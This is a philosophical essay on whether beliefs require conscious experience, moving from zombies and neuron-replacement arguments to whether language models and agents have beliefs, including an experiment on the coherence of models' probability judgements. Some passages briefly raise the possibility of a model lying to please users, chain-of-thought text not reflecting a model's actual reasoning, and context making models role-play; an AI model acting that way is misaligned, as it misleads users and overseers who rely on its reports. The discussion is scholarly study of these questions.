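While Maya is on the phone, she believes that it is raining, but there is nothing it is like for her to believe it. She may be enjoying the conversation or noticing an itch, but neither is an experience of rain. Most of what people believe is like this most of the time, which is a problem for philosophers who think that content comes from experience. They could insist that such standing beliefs are experiences, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no one is known to have done so.

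### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Galen Strawson, Mendelovici and Pitt deny that standing beliefs have content. Strawson writes that "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state", but to be disposed to be in one. On this view, nothing in Maya represents rain while she is on the phone. If the noise came from a hose, she is mistaken only in the sense that she would have a false thought if someone asked her about the weather.

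Searle and David Bourget think that Maya's belief does have content, which it gets from conscious thoughts. For Searle, the belief is about rain because it could produce a conscious thought about rain. Bourget adds that some conscious thoughts may get their own content from other experiences. Their disagreement with Strawson may be partly terminological, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Both sides agree that Maya is disposed to have certain conscious thoughts, but disagree about whether the disposition counts as an intentional state.

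Kriegel explains standing beliefs in another way:

A state s that is not an experience has content C if and only if an ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe C to s.

The ideal interpreter is perfectly rational and knows everything about the world, including what everyone experiences, except for facts about derived content. Davidson's and Dennett's similar accounts did not explain how the interpreter could have beliefs about anyone. Kriegel can answer that the interpreter's own thoughts get their content from experience. But it is odd for Maya's belief to get its content from the experiences of a being who may not exist. The interpreter would presumably ascribe the belief because of what Maya would say, think and do, and perhaps these facts alone give her belief its content.

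### Sincere words and contrary conduct

Peacocke raised a problem for the view that a standing belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Suppose a man says he is not sexist, and his conscious thoughts about women are those of someone who isn't, but he behaves in plainly sexist ways. We would naturally say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, yet the conscious thoughts he is disposed to have are all non-sexist. Searle could say that habit or feeling causes the behaviour. That is plausible if the man merely interrupts women more often than men, but less plausible if he also draws conclusions and makes plans that make sense only if he thinks women are less able. Kriegel's interpreter has an advantage here because it can consider the man's behaviour as well as his thoughts.

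Schiller argues in *Phenomenal Dispositions* that someone can also believe something without being disposed to judge that it is true. For example, a man might move his savings out of a failing business but be too frightened ever to admit to himself that it is failing. Someone who thinks belief requires this disposition could reply that the man has it but fear blocks it, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. This may be right, but we need a reason to think he has the disposition, and our only evidence is how he handles his money.

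Unconscious processing is a different challenge, because much of it could never become conscious. Vision scientists describe states in the brain's dorsal stream that guide your hand to a cup without giving you any experience of it, and linguists describe unconscious representations of a sentence's structure. Searle denies that such states are about anything, and thinks this puts him in conflict with cognitive science. Mendelovici also denies it but sees little conflict, since everyone agrees that the states have functional roles, track things in the surroundings and are useful to treat as representations. Pitt and Bourget suggest instead that some of them may be experiences we are not aware of having. This preserves the link between experience and content, but it makes experience much harder to recognise, since people usually explain what experience is by pointing to what they notice in themselves.

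Lennon, in *Are Phenomenal Theories of Thought Chauvinistic?*, considers experiments that seem to show unconscious thinking. In 2010, Strick, Dijksterhuis and van Baaren asked people to imagine choosing a roommate and gave them information about the candidates. One group then thought about the decision for a few minutes while another solved anagrams. The anagram group tended to choose better, and Dijksterhuis and his colleagues concluded that its members had been thinking about the choice unconsciously.

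Lennon replies that a standing state changed, not a thought, and that this state gets its content from the conscious judgement it disposes someone to make. Even if the experiments turn out to be unreliable, everyday life has similar cases. A father who believes that it is Wednesday, and that he must fetch his son early on Wednesdays, may come to believe that he must fetch him early today without consciously thinking about it. Lennon's reply applies here too, but the father's beliefs lead to the new one because of what they represent, and it is hard to see how they could do so if they get their content from judgements he has not yet made.

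### Schwitzgebel's dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, also thinks that belief consists of dispositions, but he includes dispositions to behave, to draw conclusions and to have experiences. If Maya believes that it is raining, she is disposed, for example, to take an umbrella, to conclude that the washing is getting wet, and to feel surprised if she opens the door to sunshine. Schwitzgebel got the idea from Ryle, but he does not try to reduce the experiential dispositions to behaviour. The dispositions hold only if other things are equal, so Maya may believe that it is raining even if she is too tired to be surprised.

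Someone may have many of the dispositions that normally go with a belief but lack others. Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between" and says it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) applies this to someone who sincerely says that the races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not. The person judges that the races are equal whenever the question comes up, but is only partway to believing it. Peacocke's man seems to be in the same position. Calling his case in-between describes him better than saying that he simply has or lacks the belief, because whether we can rely on him depends on the situation.

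Experience has a smaller role in Schwitzgebel's account than in the phenomenal intentionality theory. It is one part of the pattern that makes up a belief, and he does not use it to explain why a belief is about rain. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask whether his account needs experience. They contrast it with narrow dispositionalism, which includes only dispositions to behave and to have other mental states, but not experiences. For example, Robert Stalnaker held that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini know of no argument by Schwitzgebel that an account with experiences explains more than a narrow one that already includes inference.

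### What does a zombie believe?

Maya sometimes has conscious thoughts about rain, even if she is not having one now. Her zombie copy never does, but it takes an umbrella and says that the pavements must be wet. The views differ about whether it believes that it is raining:

| View | What Maya's standing belief consists in | Does the zombie have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strawson, Searle | A disposition to have conscious thoughts about rain | No |
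| Kriegel | A state to which an ideal interpreter would ascribe this content | Perhaps, since only the interpreter has to be conscious |
| Schwitzgebel | Dispositions to act, to reason and to have experiences | Partly |
| Narrow dispositionalism | Dispositions to act and to reason | Yes |

In *The mental lives of zombies* (2012), Declan Smithies argues that zombies have no beliefs because a creature that believes and reasons must be able to do so rationally, and rationality depends on consciousness. He rejects Searle's claim that representing requires consciousness, since he thinks there is good scientific evidence for unconscious representation. On his view, Maya's zombie copy has no reason to believe that it is raining, even if its brain carries the information that it is.

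Thomas Raleigh questions this in a *Book Symposium* on Smithies's work. If we should accept unconscious representation because science needs it, perhaps we should accept rationality in zombies for the same reason. The zombie changes its mind when it sees the neighbour's hose, and it is hard to describe this without saying that it responds to evidence. Smithies could reply that the zombie only behaves as if it had evidence, but he would then need an independent argument that evidence has to be conscious.

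### Can a zombie believe that it is conscious?

Maya's zombie copy also says "I am conscious" and complains that its tooth hurts. In *Believing Zombies*, McGinn considers whether a scientist could install in the zombie's brain the belief that it is conscious, since beliefs can be both innate and false. He objects that beliefs need reasons. We believe we are conscious because we are and because this is evident to us, and a zombie has no such reason.

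But we may be able to explain why a zombie would talk this way. Chalmers imagines a machine that can perceive a red tricycle and answer questions about it. An efficient designer would not give it access to every detail of its own workings. If we asked how it knew that the tricycle was red, it would probably say that the tricycle just looked red, rather than that sensors 78 to 84 were active. If it could reflect on its own states, it might wonder why red looks the way it does. We could explain all this without supposing that the machine had any experiences. This gives a cause for the zombie's claim, though McGinn could still say that it does not give the zombie a reason for it.

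The meaning of the zombie's words is harder to settle. A charitable interpreter might take "conscious" to refer to one of the zombie's functional properties, which would make "I am conscious" true. But the zombie insists that it means something over and above its functions, so Chalmers thinks there is a reasonable sense in which it is speaking falsely. He then imagines a being in which some inner property, neither functional nor an experience, takes the place that experience has in us. Maya would be wrong to call this being conscious, but the zombie might be right to, because it has never had anything from which it could learn the difference between that property and experience. Chalmers leaves open whether the zombie has our concept of consciousness.

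He is more confident about beliefs about particular experiences. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, returns to Mary, who has left her black-and-white room and seen red for the first time. She now has four ways to think about the quality of her experience:

- as the quality that red things typically cause in people in her community
- as the quality that red things typically cause in her
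- as "this quality", whatever it may be
- as R, a concept that picks out the quality directly, by what it is like

Suppose Jill shows Jack her favourite shape, a circle, which he has never seen before. When he thinks "this shape is a circle", he learns something he could not have worked out from the words "this shape". Similarly, Mary learns something when she thinks "this quality is R". If her colour experiences had been inverted, she would have gained a different concept and learned something different, even if every particle in her brain had been the same. So Chalmers holds that the experience helps to constitute the content of her new belief. A zombie Mary could not have R, though she might have something like the other three concepts, which would not refer to any experience.

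Maya's zombie copy says that it is conscious for the same physical reasons that she does. But if her belief about her toothache has the pain itself as part of its content, the zombie does not share that belief. This would explain how Maya might know that she is conscious. Chalmers tentatively suggests that the experience may also justify her belief.

The argument will not persuade a functionalist who thinks Mary learns no new fact. Even if it succeeds, it applies only to a special group of beliefs. Maya's belief that it is raining does not seem to contain any particular experience in the way a belief about her toothache might.

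### Replacing neurons one at a time

Our laws of nature may not allow a functional duplicate of Maya to lack experience. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that systems with the same functional organisation, at a level of detail fine enough to fix all their tendencies to behave, have the same kinds of experience. He imagines himself at a noisy basketball game:

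1. Suppose that Robot, which is made of silicon chips but has Chalmers's functional organisation, has no experience at all.
2. We could get from Chalmers to Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. Every system along the way would behave just as he does.
3. Experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, we could turn a whole field of experience on and off by swapping one neuron for one chip. No known fundamental law has a jump like this.
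5. If it faded gradually, there would be a system, Joe, for whom the bright red uniforms look a tepid pink and the roaring crowd sounds like a distant rumble. But Joe would still say, and judge, that he was having vivid experiences.
6. Joe is rational and paying attention, and nothing interferes with his thinking. It is very implausible that he could be so wrong about his own experience.
7. So Robot probably has experiences after all.

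Chalmers offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. It supports only the claim that experience supervenes naturally on functional organisation, and does not show that zombies are inconceivable. If that claim is true, a silicon duplicate of Maya can believe that it is raining even if belief requires experience.

The duplicate's experiences might be vivid but different from Maya's, so we need a further argument to show that it also shares her beliefs about what her experiences are like. Suppose that red things look blue to it. Then somewhere in the series there must be two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different colour experiences. We could give Maya a switch that changed her from one of these systems to the other. As we flipped it back and forth, a tomato would look red, then blue, then red again, and she would not notice. Chalmers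 finds this absurd and concludes that functional duplicates have the same experiences. They would then also share the beliefs that depend on those experiences, apart from any wide content that differs because their surroundings differ. However, Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports that Chalmers now thinks the argument about fading is stronger than this one.

### Could experience fade after all?

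Searle suggested that, as chips replaced your neurons, you might find yourself going blind and want to cry out, while hearing your own voice say "I see a red object in front of me." You would be right about your experience but unable to report it. Chalmers answers that nothing in Joe's brain could underlie this panic, since his remaining neurons are doing just what they did before. His own account of Mary does allow beliefs to differ without any difference in functional organisation, but there the beliefs merely concern slightly different colours. It is harder to accept that someone could panic and wish to scream without any change in how the brain is working.

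Mogensen reports that Block thinks Joe's ability to examine his own experience is failing completely, and that Chalmers begs the question if he calls it healthy just because Joe functions as Chalmers does. People with Anton syndrome are blind but believe that they can see. Chalmers replies that their thinking is impaired in other ways and Joe's is not. That difference is real, but it shows that Chalmers needs the principle that a rational person cannot be badly wrong about experience. We know this principle only from people with ordinary brains. Anyone who already distrusts what Robot says about its experience may wonder why we should trust the principle when a brain is half silicon.

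Mogensen has a reply on which Joe is not wrong. Suppose that experience is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Similarly, if we slowly replaced the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, at some stage it would be indeterminate whether we had a bronze of Aristotle, but we would never have a bronze of anyone else. So it may be indeterminate whether Joe has Chalmers's vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other experience, such as a faint pink one. Experience would then neither fade into something duller nor stop at a definite point.

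This reply depends on two controversial claims. One is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. The other is that parts of the pattern do not produce experiences by themselves. Otherwise, we could replace only the neurons for vision and leave Joe hearing the crowd, seeing nothing, and insisting that he could see. Mogensen argues that both claims are reasonable for someone who thinks consciousness is a biological process. If so, someone who already holds that view can consistently resist Chalmers, but the reply gives others little reason to adopt the view.

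Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez defend sudden disappearance instead. They suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L depends on the number of active neurons. If L is just above −0.25, H can stay steady at about 0.71. If L falls slightly below −0.25, the only steady value left is zero, so losing a few neurons could end experience altogether. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think that vividness follows such an equation, and that H would still pass through all the values between 0.71 and zero on its way down.

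Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao raise the possibility that only living tissue could duplicate the detailed functional organisation of a brain. Chalmers's principle would then still be true, but we could not draw any conclusions about silicon from it.

### Is it chauvinistic to require experience?

Lennon calls a theory of mind chauvinistic if it denies mental states to creatures that have them. For example, a theory that identifies pain with a state of human neurons wrongly implies that a Martian without neurons could not be in pain. A functionalist may think it equally wrong to deny beliefs to a zombie, since we can explain its behaviour by saying, for instance, that it thinks it is raining.

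Lennon replies that we could also explain why a zombie winces by saying that it is in pain, even though it isn't. To show that thought is like pain in this respect, he imagines someone who has the experience of thinking that it is not raining whenever we would have the experience of thinking that it is. This person says "It's raining" and reaches for an umbrella. Lennon thinks that the person is plainly irrational, and that functionalists cannot explain why, because on their view the person simply believes that it is raining. But the example works only if there is a special experience of thinking, and if that experience can be swapped for the opposite one while the rest of the person's mind stays the same. Functionalists who doubt this will see no irrationality to explain. The comparison with pain is also weaker for standing beliefs, which Lennon himself treats as unconscious.

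Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use a less exotic case, in which intelligent aliens make contact with us. We could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. Someone who ties belief to experience could reply that we would be assuming that they were conscious. Most people might do so, but a biologist who seriously doubted it would still ask what the aliens believed about us. This seems good reason to think our ordinary concept of belief does not require experience. It does not show that a creature that had never had an experience could have states that were really about something.

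Part of the dispute is about the word "belief", since everyone can agree that the zombie has what Chalmers calls a pseudobelief. But when the zombie hears the hose and reaches for its umbrella, a functionalist still disagrees with Searle about whether it has made a mistake, and with Smithies about whether it has a reason for what it does.

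## What would it mean for an AI system to have beliefs?

Maya asks a chatbot which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and it answers "Paris". If a friend gave the same answer, it would express a belief. Whether the chatbot's answer expresses one depends partly on how the chatbot works and partly on which theory of belief is correct.

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. The network turns a user's question into long lists of numbers and changes them layer by layer, so that the numbers for each word come to reflect the words before it. These temporary numbers are called activations. The network's weights, which determine how each layer changes the activations, stay fixed during a conversation. Developers set the weights by training the network first to predict existing text and then to give answers that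 people or other AI systems rate highly. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, locates a network's standing attitudes in its weights and its occurrent attitudes in its activations.

The main types of theory require different things of the answer:

| Type of theory | "Paris" expresses a belief if... | It does not if, for example... |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A state inside the system leads to the answer and combines with other states in reasoning | The answer has no connection with the travel advice the system gives |
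| Interpretationist | We predict the system best by ascribing this belief to it, along with suitable desires | The answer changes whenever we reword the question |
| Tracking | An inner state carries information about where the tower is, or has the function of doing so | The state tracks only which words people write |
| Experience-based | The system has, or could have, a conscious thought about Paris | The system has no experiences |

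### Does anything in the model represent the tower?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions that naturalistic theories place on representation. Much of their evidence comes from models that are now old. In 2023, for example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

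A probe might find information that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers altered the activations for a square, and the model then predicted moves that suited the altered board. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of training. The model did just as well on those games. But another group later argued that the model chose its moves with thousands of separate rules of thumb rather than a few general principles.

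In a 2022 experiment, researchers found the layers of the language model GPT-J that mattered most for its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed one of them so that the model answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. This looks like a change of belief, because the edit also changed other answers that depended on the tower's location. However, Chalmers points out that the change worked in only one direction. Given the words "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", as someone who believed the tower was in Rome presumably would.

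In 2025, researchers found that a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had inner features that responded to the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that it combined separately stored facts to reach an answer. This is closer to what a functionalist wants, since a belief should combine with other beliefs whatever language we use to ask about it.

A causal theorist might object that the Eiffel Tower has never affected a model that deals only with text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the tower caused people to write about it, and their writing affected the model. Besides, many current systems also take in pictures.

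Theories based on functions make it harder to say what a model's state represents. Training favours weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection favours useful traits. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces errors, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference does not matter. However, the first stage of training favoured a state that led to "Paris" because "Paris" was the next word in the text. So the state may have the function of tracking what people write about the tower rather than where the tower is, just as the frog's signal may represent dark specks rather than flies.

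Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. A model that represented some physics, for instance, would be better at predicting a physics textbook. That is plausible, but it does not fit Neander's solution to the frog problem. She held that the frog responds to light only as a means of responding to the small, dark, moving thing that reflects it, so the frog's signal represents that thing and not the light. In the first stage of a model's training, tracking the tower would be the means and predicting the word would be the end, so by the same reasoning the model's state would represent the word. The second stage gives more support to the view that the state represents the tower, because an answer can be fluent and still get a low rating for being false. If the raters check their facts, training favours the state partly because the tower really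 is in Paris.

On an externalist view, two networks with the same weights could represent different things. Suppose that by 1750 people on Earth and Twin Earth had written exactly the same words, and that we trained identical networks on the two sets of writings. The networks could end up with the same weights, but if content depends on what the writers were in contact with, one would represent H₂O and the other XYZ, and nobody could discover this by examining the networks. Chalmers suggests that we could take the surroundings into account or settle for narrow content, such as "the clear liquid around here", though it is not obvious what "around here" would pick out for a network in a data centre.

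### Agents that write down what they believe

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the case for belief is stronger for language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each agent had a file of English sentences that recorded what it had observed. The language model rated how important each sentence was, picked out the relevant ones, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, and asked what they would like to do there.

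Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that most theories imply that such agents have beliefs and desires. On Fodor's theory, a belief is an inner representation that can be true or false, has causal powers, and interacts with others roughly as common sense says beliefs do. They argue that the sentences in an agent's file seem to meet these conditions, so the agents have a language of thought, which is English. Lewis's theory gives the same result, because the designers built the agents so that their sentences would play the roles that common sense gives to beliefs and desires. Functionalists who define belief by the scientific details of human psychology may disagree. On Schwitzgebel's account, the agents would be at most in-between cases of belief unless they had experiences.

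Searle would say that the sentences in the file have only derived intentionality, because they mean something only to people who read English. The entries in Otto's notebook have conventional meanings too, but Otto understands them when he reads them. In Smallville the language model reads the file, so we still need to know whether the model's own states are about anything.

### Quasi-beliefs

An interpretationist can ignore what goes on inside an AI system, at least if their theory adds no condition about its inner workings. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether a chatbot does enough to count as acting on beliefs and desires. They reply that a person who could act only by writing text could still have both. They also point to coding agents, which divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test software, and change their plans when something fails.

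But they see three complications. The user supplies the agent's goals, each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first seems the least serious, since an employee can want to finish a task that somebody else chose. But if training has produced only a patchwork, we cannot infer the agent's beliefs from its actions in the usual way, which requires fairly stable desires. They conclude that it is still an open question whether language models have beliefs and desires.

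In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers offers a way to discuss AI systems without settling whether they have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of something that believes this. Interpretationists offer the same condition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief". If we know that a coding agent quasi-believes it is writing for Linux, we can predict which commands it will use, whether or not it really believes anything.

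A pseudobelief is what remains of a belief when we take away the experience. It still requires the right functional state, whereas a quasi-belief does not. Block's conversation machine, with its enormous list of stored replies, would therefore have quasi-beliefs but might have no pseudobeliefs. So we can know that a chatbot has a quasi-belief without knowing whether anything inside it plays the role of a belief, or whether its answer is about Paris in the way Maya's question is.

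One can even deny that chatbots have quasi-beliefs, on the grounds that their behaviour is too unstable to interpret. Chalmers answers that a system can be inconsistent on some subjects and still have a large core of consistent behaviour. For example, its answers about the Eiffel Tower may be consistent even if its answers about its own preferences are not.

### Could we read a model's beliefs from the inside?

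Chalmers also proposes propositional interpretability, which means studying what goes on inside AI systems by looking for propositional attitudes. Lewis asked how the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl believes. Chalmers asks how the facts about an AI system's network, activations and surroundings determine what it believes. Lewis supposed that his observer knew all the physical facts about Karl. Nobody knows that much about a real person, but researchers can know nearly everything about an AI system's network and what it is doing.

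Knowing which concepts are active in an AI system isn't enough to tell us what it believes or wants. If the concepts of killing and humans are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, because a system that represents an earthquake may be predicting it or trying to cause it. Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logger", a program that lists a system's attitudes as they change. If the system were playing chess, the log might record that its goal was to win and that it gave a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moved its queen.

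He reviewed the methods available in early 2025 and found that none could do this:

| Method | What it does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Finds which activations produce a given answer | Researchers must choose each fact in advance |
| Probing | Trains a program to detect a feature from activations | Researchers need to know already when the feature is present |
| Sparse autoencoders | Separate activations into millions of simpler features | They find concepts more easily than whole propositions |
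| Chain of thought | Has the model write out its reasoning | What it writes may not reflect how it reached the answer |

These methods rely on the same considerations as theories of content. A probe shows what information a state carries, as a tracking theory requires, while causal tracing shows what the state does, as a functional theory requires. Chalmers expects a complete theory of content to need both. But nobody has such a theory, and researchers can't read contents from a network without at least part of one. If the physical facts leave it open whether Maya means plus or quus, the facts about a network's activations probably leave the same question open about the network.

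Chalmers also avoids claiming that AI systems have minds, by broadening the notion of an attitude so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. A thought log could therefore be accurate without recording any beliefs in the ordinary sense. He thinks the remaining dispute about belief is partly verbal, because there are several notions of belief, but that there may also be substantive disagreement about which systems have beliefs in each sense.

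### Smolin and Wilder's experiment

If a system has even quasi-beliefs, its answers to different questions about the same matter should fit together. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by checking whether a single number for each case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict a model's answers to many different questions.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

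- **Medicine.** The model reads facts about a patient, such as age and smoking habits, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- **A game.** In Werewolf, players with hidden roles try to find out who the werewolves are. The model sees what one innocent player could see and judges whether another player is a werewolf.
- **Social science.** The model reads about an experiment and predicts which of two conditions will produce the higher average result.

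For each case they asked 16 questions. The examples here concern a patient:

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Probability from five options | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient have a screening test? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen the patient if the probability is at least 10% |
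| Bet | 4 | Win 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is 9 times as bad as screening a healthy person |

The last three examples should all lead to the same choice. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected value of 9*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.1. Screening is also the better decision above that threshold, because 9*p* is then greater than 1 − *p*. Smolin and Wilder used four such sets of questions, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

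Let *z* be the model's degree of belief about a case, between 0 and 1. We cannot observe *z* directly, but have to infer it from the answers. For question *j*, let aⱼ = 1 mean that the model says yes, for instance to screening. Smolin and Wilder assume that:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), which turns a probability into the logarithm of the odds. Because βⱼ is positive, a higher degree of belief makes a yes more likely. Yes and no are equally likely when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ, so this value gives the model's threshold for the question. A larger βⱼ makes the switch from no to yes sharper.

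Suppose β = 2 and α = ln 81, or about 4.39. The threshold is then 10%. If *z* is 0.2, the odds of a yes are 81 × (0.2/0.8)², or about 5 to 1, so the model answers yes about 84% of the time. If *z* is 0.05, it answers yes about 18% of the time. For the numerical question, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's answers vary randomly around *z*.

They estimated quantities such as α and β from one group of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. If a model's answers were largely unrelated, neither prediction would work.

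### Do more capable models have more coherent beliefs?

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. One measure was how often the predictions put a pair of cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models did much worse, and coherence generally rose with a model's overall ability.

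The most capable models also answered consistently when the wording changed. Many of the weaker ones needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. The strongest model showed little of this effect. For the best models, the single question that asked for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Adding a second hidden number for each case hardly improved the predictions.

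In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to kinds of question that they had not used to fit the equation. They gave all the decisions the same α and β and let only the stated threshold, τ, vary:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τⱼ)]

They could then estimate α and β from, say, thresholds and bets and use them to predict decisions about costs. They also fitted the equation in two domains and tested it in the third, and finally changed both the kind of question and the domain together. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked nearly all pairs correctly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions became considerably less accurate for the weaker models.

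This is good evidence that the best models have quasi-beliefs about such cases. Earlier criticisms, that a model's actions contradict its statements or that its answers change when we reword a question, seem to apply much less to these models.

### What can a sceptic still deny?

Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. An obvious reason would be that belief requires experience, but a sceptic does not need that view. A hospital could write a short program that calculates a patient's risk of kidney disease and compares it with a threshold the doctor enters. The calculated risk would perfectly predict the program's decision at any threshold, but few people would say that the program believed the patient was ill.

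The comparison is not entirely fair to the language models, because the program handles only numerical data about patients, whereas the same language model also makes judgements about werewolves and experiments from descriptions in ordinary English. But the example shows that coherence in these decisions is not sufficient for belief. The case for attributing beliefs to the model must rest partly on the range of its abilities, and a functionalist will want to know what produces that range.

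The experiment also shows little about desires. Davidson and Lewis thought that an interpreter must work out beliefs and desires together, but most of the questions here specify what the model should value, for instance by stating how bad it is to miss a case. Since each case comes with its own evidence, the results mainly concern judgements that the model forms on the spot. They do not show whether it has standing beliefs, such as a belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which it would hold even when not asked about them.

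### Answers that change with the context

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "believes" encourage people to think these systems are more like humans than they are. He and others also noted that a small change in a question could produce a very different answer. The best models are now much less sensitive to wording, at least in Smolin and Wilder's tests. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that changing the context can easily alter what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

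Suppose Maya tells the chatbot that it is 1850 and asks where the Eiffel Tower is. If the chatbot answers that there is no such tower, it may have accepted what she said or may be joining in a game. An actor says things she does not believe, but we can usually find out what she believes by talking to her after the play. It is harder to know in which conversation a chatbot is not playing a role.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each session might create a separate agent, so one might want to write poetry and another to win at chess. Or there may be a single agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, that sometimes says things it doesn't believe.

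The second reply, that the system is lying, needs independent support because it could explain away any inconsistency. Davidson's principle of charity does not help much. If we always choose the interpretation that makes the system most consistent, we may credit it with a secret plan for which we have no other evidence. We could support the reply by finding evidence, perhaps in a thought log, of an inner state that stayed the same while the answers changed.

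The first reply fits Chalmers's treatment of unreliable answers. If a model gives the same answer however we ask, he thinks this suggests a belief, even if the answer is false. If its answer depends on the prompt, he thinks the model probably makes different judgements at different times. People do this too when they have no settled opinion. But anyone who gives the first reply must also say which thing has the belief.

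### Is the believer a model, a conversation or a character?

A company may run many copies of a chatbot's model in several places. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the lasting companion who seems to be present in a conversation is therefore an illusion. A computer in Vancouver might produce one reply, a computer in Virginia the next and a computer in Texas the third. Only the written record of the conversation connects them. He compares this to a doctor handing over a patient, with the notes, to another doctor, who can read about earlier appointments but does not remember them.

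Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch is looking for the mind in the wrong place. Two copies of one model have the same dispositions, so they are more like a doctor and her exact duplicate than like two different doctors. More importantly, Keeling and Street think the believer is a character in the conversation, which different computers can sustain in turn. Similarly, in the film *The Prestige*, twin brothers take turns living as one magician, whose plans and habits continue whichever twin is on stage.

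Not every character has a mind. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons & Dragons, and Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Callum can predict what the queen will say by ascribing to her a desire for order at court. But he can predict it equally well from what Roberta wants and what she thinks the queen is like, and this also explains what happens when Roberta stops playing to argue about the rules. We therefore don't need to posit a mind for the queen in addition to the two players' minds.

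Keeling and Street consider whether we could explain a chatbot's character in the same way, as a part that some other mind is playing. They doubt that the language model is such a mind, because several models may contribute to one conversation, and there is early evidence that, outside conversations with users, models produce text that nobody can make sense of in psychological terms. They also doubt that the character exists only in the user's imagination, like Wilson, the castaway's volleyball in *Cast Away*. Two castaways would have no reason to agree about Wilson's opinions, whereas two users who made the same wrong prediction about a chatbot would see its reply and correct themselves in the same way. Since we predict the character's replies best by ascribing mental states to it, Keeling and Street conclude that it plausibly has them.

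Their conclusion depends on Dennett's view that such patterns are enough for having a mind, which they do not argue for. Their claim that the character emerges between the user and the model is harder to accept than the rest, because a coding agent may work for hours without hearing from its user, and we still predict what it will do by ascribing plans and beliefs to it. The same pattern could exist in the agent's own activity and its record of what it has done.

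Chalmers thinks that when we talk to an AI system, we are talking to a virtual entity that depends on the memory of a particular conversation. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, report that he distinguishes this entity from the model in the abstract and from any particular piece of hardware. When a single model produces the whole conversation, he identifies the speaker with a "virtual instance" of that model, which can continue from one conversation to another. When several models take turns, he identifies the speaker with the thread of the conversation.

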